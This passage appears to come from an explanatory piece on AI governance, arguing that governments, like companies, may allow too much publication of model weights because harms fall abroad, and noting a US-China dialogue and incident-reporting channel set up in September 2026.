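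A government that considers only its own security can permit too much publication of AI models for the same reason a company can, because much of the harm falls on other people. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China, because most people lack the computing power to threaten the country with them, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This may be true, but a criminal could still use a Chinese model to attack a hospital in Brazil or Kenya. The Commerce Department justified the American exemption for published weights by weighing benefits against risks, but the exemption could have the same fault if officials counted mainly American risks.

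According to AsiaOne, the two governments set up a dialogue in September 2026, along with a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. They could use the channel to tell each other when a model from one country has caused harm in the other.
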